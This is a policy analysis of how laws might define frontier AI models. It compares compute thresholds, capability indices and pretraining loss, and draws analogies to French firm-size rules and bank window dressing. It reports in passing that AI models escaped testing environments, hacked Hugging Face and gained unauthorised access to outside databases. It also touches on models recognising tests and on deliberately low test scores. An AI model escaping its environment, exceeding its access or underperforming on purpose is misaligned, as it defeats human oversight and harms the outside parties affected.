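But this argument depends on each model bringing separate costs, and many costs fall on developers instead. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company that already has a safety framework and an incident-reporting process can apply both to its next model fairly cheaply. Only the cost of testing grows in proportion to the number of models. Epoch recommends forecasting the number of developers next, and that number matters more than the number of models for laws that place duties on developers, such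 as California's.

A more basic objection is that there is no reason to expect the number of dangerous models to stay the same. For a known harm, the count should rise when more models become able to cause it and fall when defences improve. A regulator that holds the count steady can't use it to tell that the risk has changed.

There is already some evidence of risk outside the small group. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below California's 10^26 threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ziosi reports that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and expects such incidents to become more frequent. This is a reason not to assume that the number of dangerous models will stay at 15,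 though it doesn't show how many there are.

A regulator can impose duties on more models than it evaluates in depth. It could choose 16 a year for evaluation, by rank or by other signs of risk, and require incident reports and protection against theft for every model above a fixed threshold. Its workload would then be fairly predictable, and a model would not lose all its safeguards when a larger one appeared.

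The wider group would still need a suitable threshold, and 10^26 now seems too high, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and more of its models would come under the rules.

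## Whether compute or test scores pick out the most capable models

McCandlish's statement that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP is the most direct evidence yet that a compute threshold can miss frontier models. But the statement doesn't include a total for any single model or explain how Anthropic counts compute.

The counting method could matter for models near the compute threshold. Suppose a company pre-trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and makes two releases from it, adding 2 × 10^25 to each. Each release has used 9 × 10^25, but the company has used 1.1 × 10^26 on the pair. Number format matters too, because a plain count of operations treats 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic alike, although Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast. Nesov assumed 8-bit arithmetic in an earlier guess for the Opus 4 series, in the thread by backslashN.

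Public estimates allow a rough check of whether the models trained with the most compute are the most capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score, DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7 and Grok-3 scores 139.1, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while DeepSeek's models were then below 10^26. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored almost 11 points higher than Grok 4, the largest known run, and if Nesov is right, Opus 4.8 was also below 10^26. However, it came out more than ten months after Grok 4, when methods had improved.

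Large differences in compute can still go with large differences in ability. Qwen2.5-72B used about a sixtieth as much compute as Grok-3 and scores ten points lower.

### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 OpenAI models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the incident (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

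According to McCandlish, California's November review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, found that the compute threshold had left such incidents out of scope. The threshold is the whole explanation only if the models involved were below 10^26 FLOP, which is hard to confirm because OpenAI keeps its training compute secret. The law would also have to cover the same incident when a larger model caused it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or very large damage, so a hack with smaller consequences might fall outside parts of the law whatever the model's size.

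When announcing the review, the Governor of California mentioned dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The governor also proposed baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" includes companies below the 10^26 compute threshold, that threshold will matter much less in California. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

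### Why compute and capability drift apart

One reason is rising algorithmic efficiency. To measure it, researchers compare how much compute an old method and a new one need to reach the same result. If the old one needs 10^19 FLOP and the new one 10^18, efficiency has risen tenfold.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which is near the bottom of the 1.8 to 5.3 range that Epoch cites.

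This estimate may be too low for frontier models, because some improvements help more in larger runs, and Patel and Han's largest runs used ten million times less compute than California's threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design called mixture of experts raises efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25.

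Efficiency also differs between developers. The start-up Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million, according to its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger, which produced a model that predicted unseen text better than every public open-weight base model. Even the larger run was well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Magic's efficiency advantage varies by test. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is 47-fold on private code and 15-fold on mathematical reasoning.

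Reinforcement learning after pretraining also contributes to the drift. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the ECI score rose from 133.1 to 139.7, about half a year of progress at the recent pace. SB 53 counts the compute for this later training, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than a FLOP of pretraining.

Compute that a model uses while answering doesn't count towards any of these thresholds. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a working attack on a computer system, and can check whether each attempt worked. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that if a model uses enough compute while answering, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24.

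### Compute as a first filter

Ansari still considers compute thresholds a useful first screen, as do several of the researchers whose work the paper reviews, mainly because a developer knows before training how much compute it will use but not how the model will score on tests. A law can therefore require the developer to secure its computers before there is a model to steal.

A first filter should miss few dangerous models, and false alarms matter less if a later test can exempt the harmless ones. By that standard, a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations is now too high. Companies disagree about 10^25, which would cover more of the Claude models but not Magic's.

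机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. A rule could therefore look at a developer's total compute for AI research as well as its largest run. Such a rule could cover Anthropic whatever the size of each Claude model, though it would still miss a small company with very efficient methods.

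### A year behind the best, in ECI points

The ECI gives each model one number for capability, much as a chess rating does for a player. Each benchmark gets a number for difficulty and another for its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI links the three with an S-shaped curve, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. A standard curve of this kind is:

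score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the slope. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch estimates all these values together from many models' results, so it can compare two models that took different tests if other models took both tests. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

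The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so *Frontier AI Auditing*'s "no more than a year behind" means no more than about 14 points behind. At the end of July 2026, the highest score on Epoch's list was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the cutoff was 148.5. Forty-four models from ten developers scored above it, all released in the previous twelve months. That is about three times the number of models Kumar and Manning expect each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, although Epoch lists some versions of the same model separately. The 44 include smaller models such as GPT-5.4 Mini.

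The margin of error is large compared with the gap. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the line could be about three points higher or lower, which is nearly three months of progress. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 149.2, could therefore fall on either side of it.

Fourteen points also equal a year of progress only while the trend lasts. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after it. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, using both internal and public benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth on that version rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the trend broke at Claude Opus 4.5. At the faster rate, 14 points equal about six months of progress.

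A law could avoid this problem by covering every model that scores higher than the best model of a year earlier. At the end of July 2026 that model was OpenAI's o3-pro, which scored 147.5, so the line would have been only a point lower. Developers would also know the line a year ahead, because it would be the best score at that time. This would remove much of the uncertainty that makes relative definitions hard to plan for, although developers still couldn't be sure how their own models would score.

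The rule would need a fixed version of the index, though. Epoch has changed its statistical method, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), and Anthropic's version gives Fable 5 a score of 169.9, over seven points higher than Epoch's version does. Whoever writes the rule would also have to decide whether unreleased models count. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

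Any version of the index would also rank a model well behind the frontier if its only unusual strength were designing pathogens.

### When nearly every model passes

A fixed score on one benchmark is simpler than an index, but it can quickly stop being useful. In July 2025, when Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. A threshold of 50 per cent would have covered no model at first, and once the leading models all score near 100 per cent, it can't show which is ahead.

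Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, so the same gain in capability changes the score less near the top. With a slope of 0.3, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and a model five points more capable scores 82 per cent. If a model is already 12 points above the difficulty, five more points raise its score only from 97 to 99 per cent. A few faulty questions could hide a difference that small.

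Saturation matters most for a definition meant to identify the most capable models. It matters less for a capability threshold meant to catch a known harm. If every new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, then every new model belongs above the threshold, and a test that they all pass classifies them correctly. The regulator only has to make sure that passing the test really indicates the danger.

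### The argument over pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, another indicator, which doesn't saturate so easily. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, which in this case is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

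Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model reached 0.732. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

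There may be little time to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. At that pace, the unreleased model's successors would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's losses too. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

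One is that loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds later. The figures that 机器之心 gives for four OpenAI models make this clear:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A frontier definition based on loss would have shown very little progress in that time.

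Another drawback of using pretraining loss is that a developer can easily make it look worse without harming the product it sells, for instance by changing how it ends the pretraining run. Lowering a model's general test scores, by contrast, would either make the product worse or require the company to lie.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretrained models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them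 harder to monitor. Kaplan's objection is also weaker against a frontier definition than against a limit, because a definition adds duties but doesn't forbid the training.

The bigger difficulty for a definition is comparing models from different companies. Anthropic's figure for Claude 1, from March 2023, is a loss of 0.313 per token, far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, though Claude 1 is a much weaker model. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Measuring loss per byte of text, as Magic does, removes this effect. The companies would still have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

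Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add general capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using different measures at different stages would also suit a frontier definition, since compute is available before training, loss after pretraining, and capability scores once the model is finished.

### Lowering a compute line as efficiency rises

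A regulator could update an anchored compute line the way statisticians update a poverty line by repricing a fixed basket of goods. It would choose a fixed set of tests and find out how much compute a developer now needs to reach the scores that models trained with 10^26 FLOP achieved in the base year. If a developer now needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP, efficiency has risen 2.5-fold and the line falls to that amount.

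The regulator would have to decide which improvements to count. With Patel and Han's figures for 2019 to 2025, the choice changes the result more than tenfold:

| Improvement counted | Gain in efficiency | A line of 10^26 FLOP falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Better model recipes | 3.7-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Better data | 12-fold | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Both, if the gains multiply | about 44-fold | 2.3 × 10^24 |

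For a known harm, a definition should use both compute and test scores, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whichever improvement reduced the compute needed to train it. The tests should be as close to the harm as possible. Magic's results show that efficiency on code and on mathematics can differ threefold for the same pair of models, and efficiency on biology may be different again.

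Scale is harder to deal with. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a regulator that measured the gain in small runs would lower a line of 10^26 to only 9 × 10^25, while one that measured it in large runs would lower it to 2.5 × 10^25. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, at the scale they are then using. A regulator could link such short comparisons into one series, as statisticians do with a chained price index, but small errors would compound. If the regulator overestimated the gain by 10 per cent every year, the line would be 2.6 times too low after ten years.

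A compute threshold also depends on whose methods the regulator assumes. A threshold based on average methods would miss a developer as efficient as Magic, as Sen's concern about individual differences suggests. Basing it on the best known methods would cover that developer, but also many others that get far less capability from the same compute. This broader coverage is safer if capability tests can then exempt the harmless models.

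Either choice requires data that companies mostly keep secret. The regulator would need the compute for each large run, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately, and the scores of models of several sizes trained with the same methods. Every model would have to take the tests with the same compute allowance for answering, and the questions would have to stay secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, according to 机器之心. Those evaluators could collect such figures in confidence.

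## How companies respond to a line, and how each kind can be gamed

A company that knows where a threshold lies can change its behaviour, or the figures it reports, to stay on the side it prefers. This can't yet be measured well in frontier AI, because the laws are too new and developers are too secretive about compute. Economists have measured it among French employers, who face an absolute threshold, and among large banks, which face a relative one.

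### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In the years that *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) covers, a firm of that size had to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government monthly details of every labour contract. Reaching 50 employees also made it more expensive to dismiss ten or more people at once.

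They used tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and concentrated on some 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France it rose slightly just before the threshold of 50 employees and then dropped sharply. Mulligan (2013) notes from their chart that more firms had 49 employees than 45, and more than twice as many had 49 as 50.

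To estimate what the duties cost, Garicano and colleagues modelled a manager who chooses the number of workers, n, that gives the most profit:

profit = α × f(n) − w × n, if n is 49 or less

profit = α × f(n) − τ × w × n − F, if n is 50 or more

Here α is the manager's ability, α × f(n) is the firm's output and w is the wage. The duties add a fixed cost, F, and multiply the cost of each worker by τ. A manager who would otherwise employ 52 people makes more money by stopping at 49, while one who would employ 200 accepts the duties and grows past 49. A fixed cost alone makes firms cluster at 49 workers and leaves a gap just above that size, while a cost per worker also shrinks every larger firm. The French data fitted a cost per worker equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. On this estimate, the rules cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

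Other estimates are far lower. *Size-dependent regulations* (2014) also fits a model to the drop at 50, and estimates a one-off cost of about one year's average salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04 per cent. In that model, abolishing the rules would raise output per worker by a little under 0.3 per cent.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, doubt that most of the firms at 49 employees were really that small. Employers declare the headcount in the tax records themselves. It generally doesn't affect their tax, and the tax authorities don't check it. When Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt the headcounts from social security records, which cover each employee separately, the peak at 49 disappeared. By that measure, the share of firms under-reporting their headcount rose from about 50 to 70 per cent as true size approached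 the threshold.

Understating size also seems to have worked. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent where the declared headcount reached 50, but not where the rebuilt full-time equivalent did, although that is much closer to the measure in the law. Garicano and colleagues had also tried worker records. They found a less distinct drop but similar costs, because their estimate depends mostly on how few large firms there are. The size of the economic loss is therefore still in dispute, but the evidence of under-reporting is hard to dismiss.

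An AI developer that trains a less capable model to stay under a compute line reduces the risk a little, which may be what legislators wanted. The risk does not fall if the developer instead understates its compute, or if it reaches the same ability with less compute, which breaks no rule.

The French model also suggests that developers are most likely to trim runs that would only just cross the line. Publishing a safety framework costs about the same for a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP as for one of 10^27. This fixed cost may persuade a developer to trim the smaller run, but is unlikely to persuade one that plans to exceed the line tenfold.

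### Banks at the end of the year

Regulators require global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system, to hold extra capital. To identify them, regulators calculate each bank's share of the total for about 80 large banks on 12 indicators, such as total size and cross-border lending. The bank's score is the weighted average of these shares, in hundredths of a per cent. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as systemically important, and its capital surcharge rises with every further 100 points.

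Ten of the 12 indicators use only figures from the last day of the bank's financial year. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated what the scores would have been in other quarters, using data on 166 banks in the EU from 2014 to 2020. At year-end the scores of the systemically important banks fell by nearly 20 points on average, and some fell by more than 70. Many of these banks expanded again in the next quarter. Up to 13 banks faced lighter requirements as a result, and three of them stayed off the list in at least one year. The 13 banks saved more than €31 billion in required capital a year.

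Taxes or customers' own year-end habits may explain some of the fall. But Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018), in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, found in data on 97 euro area banks that scores fell further at banks close to a boundary between two surcharge levels, as one would expect if banks were aiming for the lower level. They also found that the scores of the most important banks declined over the whole period, as regulators had intended. Banks seem to have both actually shrunk and made themselves look smaller at year-end.

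Because the score is relative, one bank's window dressing affects the others. Suppose a bank has 128 units of business out of a total of 10,000, so it scores 128 and stays off the list. If its rivals shed 200 units before the year ends, the total falls to 9,800 and the same 128 units give a score of 130.6. The bank then joins the list and needs more capital, although its own business hasn't changed. Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2024) warn of this effect in *Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing* and estimate that year-end scores can be up to 15 per cent lower than at other times.

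The banks' case suggests that companies can game a relative line without knowing exactly where it will be. The banks couldn't know the final totals, but totals for 80 banks change slowly enough to predict, and a bank near a boundary could leave itself a margin for error.

### What is documented for AI and what is inferred

No public evidence shows developers clustering just below a compute threshold. Most Claude models of 2026 were below 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold, which a company trying to avoid regulation by staying below the threshold would be unlikely to do. Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 suggests only that avoidance would be possible. Looking for clustering with a French-style chart of training runs would require much better data, because with Epoch's margin of error a run of 9 × 10^25 could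 be estimated at anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26.

Under a relative line, rivals' choices can change a developer's status. Grok-3's release would have changed a developer's status under a line set at a tenth of the largest training run, but no law used that line, so nobody gained from the release in this way.

Secrecy about unreleased models is also well documented. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's best internal model scored almost seven points higher than its best released one in November. A line set a fixed distance behind the best released model would be almost seven points lower than one that counted internal models, and would cover more of Anthropic's rivals. If unreleased models did count, a leader that revealed a very strong one would raise the line and free its followers from their duties while remaining covered itself. This gives leaders a reason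 for secrecy, but companies also have many commercial reasons, and there is no evidence that this one has influenced any of them.

Padding the reference population is so far only a theoretical problem. It would matter mainly for percentile definitions, as the example of ten models and twenty tiny newcomers showed. Bank regulators' assessment is for banks with more than €200 billion in exposures, so adding many small banks can't dilute it. A percentile rule for AI could similarly count only models above a fixed size.

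A capability bar gives developers a reason to want low scores, and so does the EU's procedure for rebutting its presumption. A developer can get lower scores without cheating, because half-hearted testing reveals less than thorough testing. It can also choose its evaluator. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. Anthropic is warning about incentives here, not reporting actual cases. It is also an inference that a developer would let a model underperform to escape legal duties.

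The inference is more plausible for some bars than for others. A poor score on a test of pathogen design does a company no commercial harm, unlike a poor score for general ability. A regulator therefore has most reason to do its own testing for the bars best suited to known harms.

### Knowing in advance, and checking afterwards

A definition that companies can't game can still be unfair to those that have to plan around it. California's criteria for a better definition include letting developers know early whether it applies to them and letting outsiders verify that.

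| Kind of line | Can a developer know before training? | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, on compute | Usually, if it plans its later training too | The developer's records of chips and running time |
| Relative, on compute | Only if a regulator announces the number in advance | The same records from the leading developers as well |
| Anchored, on compute | Until the next revision for efficiency | The developer's records, and the tests behind the revision |
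| Capability bar | No, although it can make a forecast | Access to the finished model and a sound test |

Relative lines make planning harder in AI than in banking. A bank's score moves by tens of points in a year, whereas Grok-3 raised a line set at a tenth of the largest training run about ninefold in one day. A developer could start a run expecting to be covered and finish it exempt. The reverse can happen under a top-N rule if a larger model leaves the ranking, for instance because its developer withdraws it.

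Absolute compute lines are the easiest to plan around but depend heavily on what the developer reports. The French case shows that reported numbers can be badly wrong when nobody checks them. The under-reporting was detectable only because employers had made separate records for another purpose and had less freedom to change those. An AI regulator could look for something similar, such as a cloud provider's bills or a chip supplier's sales records.

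Complicated counting rules make checking harder still. The headcount in French labour law gave different weights to part-time, temporary and subsidised workers, and neither staff nor unions had the contract details needed to calculate it. A definition of training compute with many exceptions would be hard to check for the same reason, even if each exception made sense by itself.

### The dispute over 10^25

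Companies can also try to move the line. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and a capability threshold might follow. In an earlier post, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic had suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million.

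OpenAI had published a rival proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to define its thresholds.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained a confidential draft bill by Anthropic in October. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the bill turned the June ideas into legislative language. David Sacks objected on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*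 (Constantin, 2026) describes Sacks as preferring product liability to an approval regime.

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Four days later, McCandlish replied that the lower line would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

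The figure of a hundredth looks too low, because it implies that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as the largest publicly known run. Sacks's objection is stronger where it says "eventually", because the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will keep growing. But the June test also has a financial half, so a start-up with $20 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $50 million would be exempt however much compute it used. Whether the bill would reach most of Silicon Valley therefore depends on whether it keeps the financial test and how the amounts change. The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation, so if AI revenues grow faster than prices, more companies will cross it every year.

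Sacks and McCandlish can both be right about costs. McCandlish counts models, and an efficient developer has more of them between 10^25 and 10^26. Sacks compares costs with company size, and a safety framework that Anthropic already has would be a new expense for a small firm.

Safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side, and on 20 October Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). One of their complaints was about a different line, the amount of harm a model must threaten before a court can block it, which the draft took from California's definition of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, says that people worried about AI want such lines lower and industry wants them higher. A low compute line achieves less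 if the harm line is so high that the government can rarely act.

### Remedies

Financial tests are easy to plan around when they use last year's accounts, and auditors already check total revenue. "AI-derived" revenue is less reliable because a company with many products has to decide how much of its income comes from AI. A Michigan bill doesn't use compute at all and covers any company that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. But money is a poor measure of danger. The strong model from Magic's larger run cost about $4 million to train, which is below even Michigan's $5 million threshold for a single model.

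Combining several indicators helps less than one might hope. The bank score uses 12, but banks still lowered it because it is an average. Suppose a bank has a score of 140 and a 300-point share of the derivatives market. Derivatives have a weight of 6.67 per cent, so cutting that share to 140 points lowers the score by 10.7, to 129.3, and the bank leaves the list without changing anything else.

How a rule combines its indicators therefore matters more than how many it has. If a rule requires high values on all of them, a developer can escape by lowering one. If exceeding any one threshold is enough to be covered, the developer has to stay below them all, but the rule also covers more harmless companies. Anthropic's framework mixes the two approaches. A developer that spends $1 billion on research can't escape by cutting revenue, but it can by staying below 10^25 FLOP. A rule meant to catch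 efficient developers would need a way to include them despite their low compute, such as a capability test or a decision by the regulator.

Bank supervisors already have that kind of discretion and can, in exceptional cases, add a bank whose score is below 130. Garcia and colleagues think their findings show the value of such judgement. But three banks stayed off the list even though supervisors had this power, so regulators with discretion still need good data. Designation also makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether they will be covered. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its criteria and giving notice before the new duties start.

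Better measurement has a more encouraging record. Allen and Saunders, cited by Garcia and colleagues, found that much of the window dressing of American banks' capital ratios disappeared when regulators made more use of quarterly averages. In March 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets the international rules, proposed daily averages for the main items in the bank score. Companies can't window-dress training compute in this way, because a total can't shrink again after the reporting date. But averages over several years would suit revenue and spending tests, where a company could otherwise shift a payment from one year to the next.

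Grace periods help companies foresee their duties more than they prevent gaming. In 2015 a French firm had to set up a works council only if it had reached 50 employees in at least 12 of the past 36 months, and it then had another year to comply. Askenazy and colleagues found no cluster of firms stopping at 11 months to avoid the requirement. In AI, a year of grace would exempt many models for most of the time they are among the best. A delay is reasonable for duties that take time to organise, such as hiring an independent evaluator, for which Anthropic's framework allows six months after enactment. A delay makes no sense for protecting a model against theft, because someone may want to steal it on the day training ends.

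## Whether a definition means the same in every country

The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size, is below 60 per cent of the median in their own country. Someone in Luxembourg can therefore count as at risk on an income far above the Bulgarian line, even after allowing for lower Bulgarian prices. The EU could instead draw one line for everyone at 60 per cent of the median income across the whole EU.

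This example compares the two methods in an invented union of two countries with five people each. Monthly incomes, in euros adjusted for purchasing power, are 1,200, 1,700, 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 in the richer country and 500, 700, 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 in the poorer one.

| Line | Poor in the rich country | Poor in the poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| National lines (€1,800 and €600) | 2 | 1 |
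| One line for the union (€930) | 0 | 2 |
| One line, after every income in the rich country doubles (€1,320) | 0 | 3 |

A single line for both countries puts all the measured poverty in the poorer one. It also makes that country's poverty rate depend on incomes abroad, since a third person there is counted as poor when only the richer country gets richer. National lines avoid this, and they fit Townsend's view that poverty means being unable to live as others in the same society do. But they count the person on €1,700 as poor and not the person on €700.

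### A common line for poor countries

Statisticians compare incomes in different currencies using purchasing power parities (PPPs), which are exchange rates that equalise what money buys (World Bank, *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines*, 2025). Suppose a basket of goods costs $10 in the United States and 200 crowns in another country, so the PPP is 20 crowns to the dollar. If the market rate is 50, a daily income of 60 crowns is worth $1.20 at a bank but buys as much as $3.00 would in the United States. The two rates differ because living costs are lower in poorer countries, which the World Bank attributes to services that countries don't trade with each other, such as haircuts.

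In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. It converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into dollars at new purchasing power parities (PPPs) and took the middle one, Burkina Faso's $3.04, which it rounded. The new PPPs alone would have raised the line to about $2.50. Most of the remaining increase came from countries that had raised their own lines because better surveys recorded more of what people consume, such as food eaten outside the home.

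A revision raised the estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, although nobody's living conditions had changed. The poverty line and the income data changed at the same time, according to Our World in Data, a research website. The count fell by 45 million in South Asia, where a new Indian survey recorded higher consumption, and rose by 111 million in sub-Saharan Africa. Pakistan's rate went from 4.9 to 16.5 per cent, according to ProPakistani's *44.7% Pakistanis Living Below Poverty Line* (2025).

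The World Bank warns against adding up national poverty rates, because each country measures poverty differently, but it recommends the national line for a country's own policies. It also publishes a "societal" line that combines absolute and relative measures, much like Ravallion and Chen's weakly relative formula. When the Bank introduced this line in 2018, it was $1 a day plus half the national median, or $1.90 a day if that was higher. A country with a median of $1.60 had a line of $1.90, and one with a median of $20 had a line of $11.

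### Frontier compared with which models?

A relative definition of frontier AI involves the same choice, because it can compare a model with all models worldwide, with those made in a particular country, or with those on sale there.

A rule might cover every model within 14 points of the top score on Epoch's capabilities index. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 162.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 149.2. Suppose, for illustration, that Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scores 142, that a small Korean developer's model scores 125, and that no other models exist.

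| Model | All models worldwide | Models made in its own country | Models on sale in Europe | On sale in Europe, if Fable 5 is not |
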